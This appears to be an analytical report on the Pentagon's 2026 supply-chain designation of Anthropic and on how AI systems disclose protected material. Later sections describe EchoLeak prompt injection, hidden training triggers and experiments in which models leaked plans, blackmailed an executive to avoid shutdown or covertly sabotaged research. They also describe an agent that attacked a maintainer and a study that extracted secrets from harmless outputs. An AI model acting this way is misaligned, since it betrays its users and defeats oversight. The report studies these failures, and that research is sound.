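Some of Anthropic's reasons were about performance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" if used for mass surveillance. That would be a failure of neutrality as to intent. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military.

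Anthropic's limits partly reflected what its models could safely do, like the maximum load printed on a ladder. But Anthropic also held that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and that dropping the limits would contradict its own values. These reasons concern which uses are acceptable, rather than what the product can safely do. Because Anthropic gave both kinds of reasons, each side could easily describe the refusals in its own way.

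At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let him compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

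Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban on contractors had no basis in statute.

### Two laws and two courts

The formal designation is dated March 3. Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

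| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
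| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in the San Francisco case left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. She objected to the breadth of the measures. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she observed that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

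In April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against having courts supervise how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

Lin's August ruling went further than her injunction. She held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and applied a law about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. Their conduct also made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage. A few days before he called Claude a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Agencies then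 discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

A month later the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges held that motive does not matter under the statute, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two results are compatible. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

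Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts, but not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

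The lawsuits did not stop the department from removing Claude. In early March its chief information officer had ordered Claude off all systems within 180 days, by the start of September. The department missed that deadline by a few weeks but had stopped using Claude by early October. The military had therefore relied for more than six months on a product whose maker it called an unacceptable national security threat. That looks inconsistent, though removing a working system during a war may be more dangerous than leaving it in place for a while.

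### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

During the dispute, officials often spoke of three different risks as though they were one. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to rank the targets for an imminent strike and gets nothing useful back. The contract may forbid that use, so the officer has to wait for permission. The model may decline because of how its maker trained it. Or the maker may have accessed the network and disabled the model. The first problem calls for a better contract, the second for a different model, and the third for a closed network.

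#### Remote control

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. The military would then, he argued, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business. According to them, once the company hands the model over, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what military users type. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before installation. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor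 that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

The government offered no evidence against any of this. By the summer its lawyers had stopped defending the claim about interference mid-operation, and Judge Lin treated the point as conceded. The statements came from Anthropic's own executives, so they would have been stronger if the department's engineers had confirmed them. But the department had the systems, was auditing them for malicious intrusions, and had good reason to report any back door it found. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic could not switch Claude off on a classified network.

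#### Contract terms

The two prohibitions Anthropic insisted on were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the department was keeping them.

The department's most reasonable complaint was probably that Anthropic's contractual limits could cause delay. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, but a commander who intended to honour the contract could still have been delayed by having to call the company. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued on similar grounds that a company embedded in military systems can't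 reserve "a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael also cited a time when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

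A buyer that disagrees with a supplier over contract terms can ordinarily buy from someone else. Anthropic said repeatedly that it would help the department move to another supplier. It wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate their terms.

#### Trained dispositions

Once the claim about remote control was gone, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. An air gap would not prevent this.

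The court record contains one example of Claude refusing government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, and it declined some of their prompts. The record doesn't describe the refused prompts, but they may have been legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens, which a model trained for the general public has good reason to treat warily. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and nothing suggests that the agency suspected malice. Still, the episode shows that a model can get in the way of lawful government work even when nobody at the company has made a decision about that work.

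In April, the appeals court asked whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the majority relied on Anthropic's influence before delivery. The judges wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

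The majority had identified a real difficulty. The department can keep a model it has tested, which gives the maker no further influence but means the model goes out of date, or it can keep installing new models, as NSPM-11 urges, and depend on the maker each time.

Lin thought the department's own tests adequately addressed the fear of a planted flaw. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate its intended work and compare the results with those of earlier models and with human responses. The government produced no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, so she was right to give its fears little weight in a lawsuit. From an engineering standpoint, though, the fear is more reasonable than the government's lawyers made it sound. Passing the tests is little evidence that a model has no flaw set off by a rare trigger, and a developer who wanted to hide a flaw could choose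 a trigger that the tests were unlikely to include.

The same argument applies to Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which also shape their models in training and could hide things in them. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust in the company as the only difference. A buyer who can't inspect a product may reasonably care about the seller's attitude toward them, but a seller's open refusal to allow certain uses doesn't make it more likely to sabotage the product secretly.

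If the department's concern about training is sound, it counts against treating any commercial model as a neutral tool. Henderson wrote in her dissent that, in practice, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What each side took a model to be

The department seems to have held two conflicting views of Claude. In negotiations, it treated Claude as equipment like a truck, which the military could use however it chose within the law, whatever the manufacturer thought. But it justified the designation with concerns that nobody has about a truck, describing Claude as opaque, easy to manipulate and possibly full of hidden biases.

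A defender of the department could say that the military wants neutral tools, concluded that Claude wasn't one, and went to other suppliers. That argument is consistent, and it fits the January memo, which treats objectivity as a requirement rather than a given. But the department's accusation against Claude rested largely on properties that Claude shares with its replacements. At the hearing on May 19, Judge Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neither remark depends on who made the model, so two judges who voted for the government described language models much as critics of the neutral-tool view do.

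Anthropic also described its models differently in different settings. In court it stressed that a deployed Claude is a static file, which the customer tests, installs and controls. In the negotiations it stressed that these models have edge cases and failure modes that their maker understands best, and in its evidence to the court it acknowledged that a model's responses can diverge from the goals of the people who trained it. Both descriptions can be true, because "static" only means that the weights stay the same, so a static model keeps any flaws it acquired in training.

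So each party described a model as a controllable object when it wanted to be free of the other's interference, and as having tendencies of its own when it wanted a say in how the other behaved. The facts that came out in court partly support both descriptions. The customer controls whether Claude runs and what it can access, and Anthropic determines much of how Claude tends to answer. The department's lawful-use clause doesn't change those tendencies, because a contract doesn't alter the model's weights.

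### Whether a model without its maker's limits is neutral

The department could go further and ask a supplier to train the model not to refuse requests. The model would then do what its user asked more often, which would make it more neutral as to intent. It might still not be neutral as to values, because training also affects its answers in less visible ways.

Suppose an analyst gives a model 10,000 social media accounts and asks it to flag the suspicious ones. Refusing would plainly impose a judgment on the analyst, but complying also requires one, because the analyst hasn't defined "suspicious" and the model's training has to fill the gap. The model might give weight to new accounts, foreign languages, anger at the government, or posts made at four in the morning, and each choice would produce a different list of people. This judgment is harder to notice than a refusal because the list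 may look objective.

Removing a restraint can abruptly change a model's behaviour, as happened with Grok. In July 2025 its maker, xAI, instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a change in the instructions, not the underlying language model. xAI had been trying to remove a bias, not to elicit praise of Hitler, but the model's other tendencies determined what replaced it.

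The differences are smaller on ordinary political questions. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from the left and from the right, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, whereas Grok refused almost none.

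Anthropic designed this test and used its own model for the grading, so a two-point difference means nothing, but the company had no reason to favor Grok. All these models are now more than a year old. On this evidence, Grok and Claude were about equally fair to the two American parties, although their makers have very different reputations. That gives little support to the charge that Claude was partisan or to the expectation that Grok must be.

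The test also has little bearing on the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It can compare an essay for Democrats with one for Republicans, but a request to track the movements of every adult in Ohio has no partisan counterpart. A model could score 100% for even-handedness whether it refused that request or carried it out. The department's planned benchmarks for objectivity would have the same limitation if they measured only partisan lean.

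Defenders of the neutral-tool view might reply that absolute neutrality is too much to ask, since even a thermometer has some error, and that a buyer who knows the direction and size of a model's bias can correct for it. This is a good answer where somebody can measure the bias, as in the test with paired essays. It helps less with the analyst's 10,000 accounts, because there is no agreed list of suspicious people to check the model's list against.

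The department's move to several suppliers may help a little here. Michael defended it mainly as a way to avoid depending on one company whose model might fall behind. He also told Vincent that users on Maven preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, and that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If the models also differ in judgment, an analyst could give the same accounts to two of them and look closely at the names that appear on only one list. The comparison would reveal some of the choices each company made in training its model, but not the choices both companies made in the same way. There are probably many of those, since companies train their models on much of the same public text.

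## Assistants and agents that disclosed protected material

In the dispute over Claude, the government never showed that a supplier had tampered with a model. AI systems have still disclosed protected material, usually for more ordinary reasons: a user pastes a document into the wrong program, a programmer makes a mistake, a model follows instructions in an outsider's message, or a model sends out something nobody asked it to send. Only some of these failures are related to how language models work.

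### When the user is at fault

In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of CISA had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency that published Lai and Spring's case for treating AI as ordinary software. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automatic alerts. The agency replied that its head had permission to use ChatGPT and had used it only briefly.

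By Politico's account, the documents left the government's control when the user uploaded them, before ChatGPT generated any output, so probabilistic inference played no part in the disclosure. Uploading them to a free translation website would have disclosed them just as easily. ChatGPT did what its user asked. The remedies are also familiar: training staff, blocking unapproved sites, and giving people an approved alternative such as GenAI.mil.

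Mistakes like this are probably common. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers already use AI covertly at work. Jungco's *Public AI App Data Exposure* (2026) advises staff to verify what was exposed, preserve the evidence, contain the damage and work out whether they have to notify anyone, which is much like the drill for a spillage.

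Chatbots give users more reason to share protected material than most software does, because their answers improve with more detail. A search engine needs only a few words, but a tired official may paste a whole contract into a chatbot to get a better answer. This makes it risky to give chatbot access to people who handle secrets, although they still decide what to paste.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

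Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches and summarises a worker's emails, documents and chats. Employers can use labels to keep some of this material from it. For example, a worker marks an email "Confidential", and an administrator writes a rule that excludes everything with that label. According to Microsoft's documentation, an excluded item can still appear among the sources of an answer, but Copilot does not open it or use its contents.

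Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the rule while it was working. The tester sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

In early 2026 the rule stopped working for the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot summarised confidential emails in them. The problem does not seem to have affected other folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue".

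The fault lasted at least four weeks for some customers. According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft logged it on February 3 and began sending a fix within three hours, but by February 19 the fix had still not reached the last affected systems. Microsoft dated the problem from January 21. Office365ITPros takes that to be the day customers first complained, which would mean the fault began earlier. The Stack thought it might be the day of a faulty update.

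Microsoft's explanation was brief, but the fault was probably in ordinary code. Poor judgement by the model about what is confidential would not explain why a label worked in the Inbox but not in Sent Items. A program that fetches emails for the model could easily cause that difference if a programmer had left two folders out of a check. Microsoft also corrected the fault with a configuration update, which does not sound like a change to a model's weights. The model apparently received text that the code should have withheld under the employer's rule, and summarised it as the worker asked.

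Ordinary testing should have caught this. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious place to check. If a company uses five labels and its mail program has ten folders, fifty test emails would cover every combination, and each would clearly pass or fail. A pass would also be stronger evidence than it was for the depot's model, because a filter that follows a fixed rule should keep passing until somebody changes the code.

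It is less clear how much harm the fault did. Microsoft said in a statement, which The Stack printed in full, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is somewhat reassuring, since users had written the affected emails themselves. But Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries inside them.

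A similar fault on a secret network could do more damage. An officer might ask the assistant to summarise the week's work, then forward the summary to a wider list without noticing that one line came from a Secret email about a patrol route and had lost its marking. The officer should have checked, but people ask for summaries to avoid rereading everything.

The Stack also quoted Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, who said that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Customers on classified networks are less exposed to this risk because they can test each new version before using it, but they would still have to think to test the Sent Items folder.

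### EchoLeak and prompt injection

Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft Copilot and in January 2025 found a flaw that it named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an outsider could send a worker an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and expose material from the worker's files without the worker clicking on anything.

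Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. It attempted a repair in April but found further problems in May. The company said no customers were affected, so EchoLeak was a demonstrated weakness with no known theft.

Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*. The model treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. Prompt injection also affected the recruiter whose model followed a line hidden in a CV.

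#### Why the old cure does not work

Prompt injection sounds like a much older flaw called SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Many early websites built queries by putting visitors' text directly into commands, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL where the site expected a surname could make the database run it.

Programmers found a reliable fix. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately to fill the blank. The database never treats the contents of the blank as a command, much as a clerk who finds "burn all the files" in the surname box of a paper form would treat it as a name.

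David C argues that this cure has no equivalent for a language model, because a model's input has no blanks. The operator's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around the email to show that it is only data, but the markers are also tokens. Using markers and training the model to prioritize its operator both make it less likely to obey the email, but neither makes obedience impossible. Blocking suspicious phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can always reword the message.

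David C therefore prefers to compare a model to a *confused deputy*, the programmers' term for a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. A hotel receptionist who can open every room is in this position when someone claims to have lost a key, but the hotel can tell the receptionist to check that person's passport against the booking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no equally dependable check, and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

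Adir Gruss, who cofounded Aim, described nearly the same cause to Goldman but was more hopeful about a fix. He said the basic flaw was that agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a new design might separate the two, either inside the model or in the software around it. He compared EchoLeak to the flaws that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s.

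It is hard to say who is right, partly because even with a perfect separation, someone or something would still have to decide which senders may make which requests. Emails often contain instructions that the user wants followed. If a colleague writes "please send the figures to Dana by Friday", a useful assistant should offer to send them.

#### Whether ordinary practice would have stopped it

Microsoft had tried to prevent such attacks at several points in the system. Gruss thought these defenses failed because AI is so unpredictable and gives attackers so many ways in. He had a security business to promote, but the incomplete fix in April suggests that the problem was hard even for people who knew what to look for.

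Restricting what the system could reach would have worked better than trying to control the model's behavior. EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been limited to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it was reading, because a stranger has no right to see any of the worker's files. But a strict version of that rule would also block useful work. When a customer emails to ask where an order is, the worker wants Copilot to read the email and look up the order in the company's records, and the rule would forbid that.

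*Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of the privacy risks of language models by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), points out that some disclosures result from how users, models and other components interact, not from the model alone. EchoLeak needed a model that obeyed the email, access to the worker's files and a way to get the contents out. Engineers can't reliably stop a model from obeying such an email, but they can remove the way to get the contents out.

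An air gap would prevent an attack like EchoLeak from sending files on a classified network to an attacker over the internet. It gives less protection against the malicious text that starts such an attack, because intelligence agencies deliberately collect text written by their adversaries. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise the contents of a captured laptop on which the owner had left instructions for the model. The owner could not get any files back, but the instructions might cause the model to omit the most important document from its summary, or to copy a source's name from another file into a report with a wider readership.

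David C also recommends logging everything the model reads, writes and does with its tools, since an attacker will usually have to refine an attack and the failed attempts may reveal it. Logging is ordinary practice and worth doing, but it gives less warning with a captured laptop, whose owner could have practised the attack elsewhere.

In EchoLeak, Copilot followed an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. The system was not neutral as to intent, and the cause was a feature that all current language models share.

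### Anthropic's experiment with company agents

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a model would betray its employer without anyone tricking it. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that the researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. They gave each model the role of email agent at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails and send its own. In many versions they gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

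In one scenario, the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Someone who appeared to work for a competitor then wrote asking for confidential plans. The researchers made it clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would not improve its standing by agreeing. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%.

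The blackmail scenario attracted more attention. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was going to shut the model down at five o'clock and replace it, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the share of runs in which five of the models threatened to expose the affair:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
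| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers also ran control versions without the pressure. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in one run out of a hundred. So the models leaked because of the threat or the conflict, not at random.

The control runs may be the most worrying part for a secret network. A tester who tried only ordinary office tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong with any of these models, including those that leaked every time their goal conflicted with the company's.

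Leak rates can also vary a lot between versions. The rate fell from nearly every run with Sonnet 3.6 to one in 25 with Sonnet 3.7, the same company's next model. This is an encouraging sign of what training can do, but it also means that an agency couldn't have tested one model and assumed the other would behave the same way.

The operator was arguably at fault for some of the leaks, because it instructed the model to promote American competitiveness and then acted against that goal. The model could not satisfy both the goal and the company, and a new employee given two contradictory instructions might also choose badly. But this conflict does not explain why models also resorted to blackmail in versions where the researchers gave them no goal and said that the replacement would have the same aims.

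#### Whether the scenarios were too contrived

Anthropic's researchers conceded that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer better options. For example, emails in some versions showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, which discouraged the model from trying persuasion itself. The 96% rate is therefore evidence of how the model behaves when its options are restricted, but it doesn't predict how often the model would behave that way in a real workplace.

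Salib defends the experiment on three grounds. First, the researchers did not tell the models to pursue a goal at all costs, as earlier researchers had. Second, situations with few good options are common in real life, since companies replace old models whenever better ones come out. Third, the models misbehaved less in runs where they suspected a test, so the laboratory rates may be too low. The last point is suggestive, but the runs in which a model voiced suspicion may have differed in some other way.

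A better reply for national security is that an adversary can contrive the scenario. The story of Kyle is unlikely to come about by accident, but a foreign intelligence service that managed to get text in front of a model could write the emails about the shutdown and the polite request for the plans, and keep revising them until they worked.

Ordinary precautions would still have prevented most of the damage. If a person must approve everything an agent sends outside the organisation, the agent cannot email plans to a competitor on its own. But agents are supposed to save people time, and someone who has to approve 200 messages a day will soon stop reading them properly. Checking five a day is manageable, but an organisation with so few messages probably didn't need an agent to send them.

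Salib concludes that the law will soon have to stop treating advanced AI systems as passive tools. The experiment shows that a model can exceed its user's intent without a bug in the surrounding code or a hidden instruction from outside, but it does not establish this conclusion for systems in general use.

#### Whether newer models do the same

The models in that experiment are old, and Anthropic's newer ones do much better on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

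The near-zero figure for Sonnet 4.5 is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic had trained the model on artificial scenarios similar to the test. In situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

The score for Haiku 4.5 is doubtful for another reason. In a passage from the model's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic says it chose not to give full results because Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had often written that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

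The scores of later Claude models are better evidence because Anthropic did not train those models on the look-alike scenarios. However, their training text may have included published accounts of Kyle, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the misconduct. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when a model acted as an agent, it reverted to patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off.

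Training an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced its misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% of test runs to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked as well as Anthropic's largest set of such examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

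This result is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is neutral in every sense. Anthropic made its models less likely to blackmail people, and so closer to neutral in intent, by teaching them its own view of right and wrong. The Pentagon had objected to the influence of Anthropic's values, but in these tests those values helped keep the model from misusing what it had read. The evidence comes from one company's work on its own models, and other methods may have the same effect.

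Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, calls the near-zero rate "the wrong lesson" for intelligence agencies, because a model with trusted access could distort their analysis without blackmailing anyone. Graves proposes that agencies apply counterintelligence methods to models.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used new scenarios and newer models from six companies. In one scenario, Marcus, the fictional founder of a failing start-up, tries to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself while GPT-5.5 works as an agent on his laptop. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him by removing the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it found evidence of the fraud, sent details from the laptop to the lawyer handling the company's closure, and later warned investors after Marcus had told it to stop.

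In the second run, the model disclosed its user's private files against his orders, though many people would think it did the right thing. A government agency would want to know in advance what its model might do, and whom it might tell, if it found evidence of a crime in a classified file. In another scenario, models coached people to disclose confidential information, so a model that cannot send a file itself may still influence someone who can.

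Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they warn against using their results to rank models. They ran each model only 20 times in each scenario. In a scenario about research that the models had reason to object to, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did. Twenty runs without interference are weak evidence, because by the same calculation as for the depot's model, a model with that record could still interfere secretly in up to about 14% of runs.

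### Disclosures outside the laboratory

Agents have also misbehaved with real people and systems. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

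The actual leaks have been more mundane than these two cases, neither of which was a leak. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported in September that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the agents oblivious to privacy. Two months later, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine review, so it read through the computer's settings and exposed passwords that were in use.

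These agents disclosed information their users would have wanted to keep private, without being threatened or given a secret goal. They seem to have just been doing their work. If so, they exceeded their users' intent through something more like carelessness than betrayal.

Carelessness may be the more common problem. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks that involved publishing corporate material. Cyberhaven, the data security company that ran the tests, sells protection against leaks and so had a reason to choose difficult tasks, but the screenshots were real. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes a case closer to Anthropic's scenarios, in which Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster,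 experimented with an agent called Cass. One experiment with one agent is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

Ordinary software precautions work well against the mundane leaks. Companies can keep valid passwords off the machines where agents review code, deny agents permission to publish, and scan everything for secrets before publication. These precautions predate AI agents, because human programmers also post passwords by mistake. They are more urgent with agents, because an agent may save hundreds of screenshots that no person looks at.

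On a classified network, an administrator can prevent the model from sending or publishing anything. But the model must still answer its users, and an answer can reveal part of a secret even when every sentence in it looks harmless.

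## An experiment that recovered secrets from harmless answers

A language model can reveal a secret number while doing an unrelated task. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models a number to protect, then asked for something harmless, such as a list of random numbers. A second program often recovered the protected number from the lists. In the main tests, nobody tricked the models and no code around them failed, so the results bear directly on whether a model can be neutral as to information.

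### How the researchers recovered the numbers

The researchers tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They went through these steps with each:

1. They drew a random secret of one, two, four or eight digits and put it in the model's standing instructions, with orders never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it.
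2. They sent the model ordinary requests of 18 kinds, including number lists, recipes, quizzes and tables of invented data.
3. They repeated this for 1,000 secrets of each length and collected ten answers per secret to each kind of request.
4. They trained decoders on most of the answers and tested them on the rest. A decoder here is a small language model that reads an answer and guesses the secret.

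The decoders saw only the text that any customer would see. The researchers also made 160 direct requests for the secrets, ranging from a polite question to an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the models refused every one.

The decoders did much better. They recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where a blind guess would be right 1% of the time. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. For eight-digit secrets, they recovered 41% of the individual digits from Gemini, including the first digit every time.

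To reach 82%, the researchers trained the decoder on 50,000 secrets, instead of the 1,000 used for the other figures, and had it choose each request based on its guesses so far. It asked for 100 random four-digit numbers, guessed the secret's first digit (7, say), asked for 100 numbers beginning with 7, and continued until it had guessed all four digits. Without these follow-up requests, recovery from Opus was 44%. The follow-ups didn't help with Gemini.

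GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast largely resisted the attack. Decoders recovered Grok's single-digit secrets 99% of the time but learned almost nothing about its two-digit secrets. According to Fairoze and colleagues, neither model leaked anything about secrets of four or more digits. But they also report that decoders correctly guessed the first digit of eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which is hard to reconcile with Grok leaking nothing.

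These results are all best cases, because the researchers report whichever request and decoder worked best on each model. In the two-digit tests, the decoders had also seen every test value during training, which seems fair because a real attacker could practise on all 100 values too. As a check, the researchers retrained the decoders with the secrets shuffled, and the advantage over guessing almost disappeared.

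Requests for lists of numbers the same length as the secret leaked the most, while requests for recipes and stories revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But when the researchers used a single-digit secret and 178 requests from real users, they could still identify the secret after deleting every digit from the answers. A decoder that compared the meanings of the answers was right in 61% of trials with Opus, and one that used only their length was right in 41% with GPT-5.4. It is not obvious why the secret digit would affect the length of an answer.

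The evidence for secrets in words is weaker. The researchers gave Opus some facts about one imaginary user, asked it for routine emails, and trained a decoder to tell which facts it had been given. The decoder detected 64% of the facts Opus had been given but also reported 32% of those it had not. A simple search for explicit mentions detected 8% of the given facts with a 2% false-alarm rate. At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 14%.

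### Why avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is *suppression*, meaning that a model told to protect a value avoids writing it. Suppose the secret digit is 7, and the model never writes 7 but picks each digit at random from the other nine, with equal probability. The chance that a particular one of those nine, such as 4, is still missing after *n* digits is (8/9)ⁿ.

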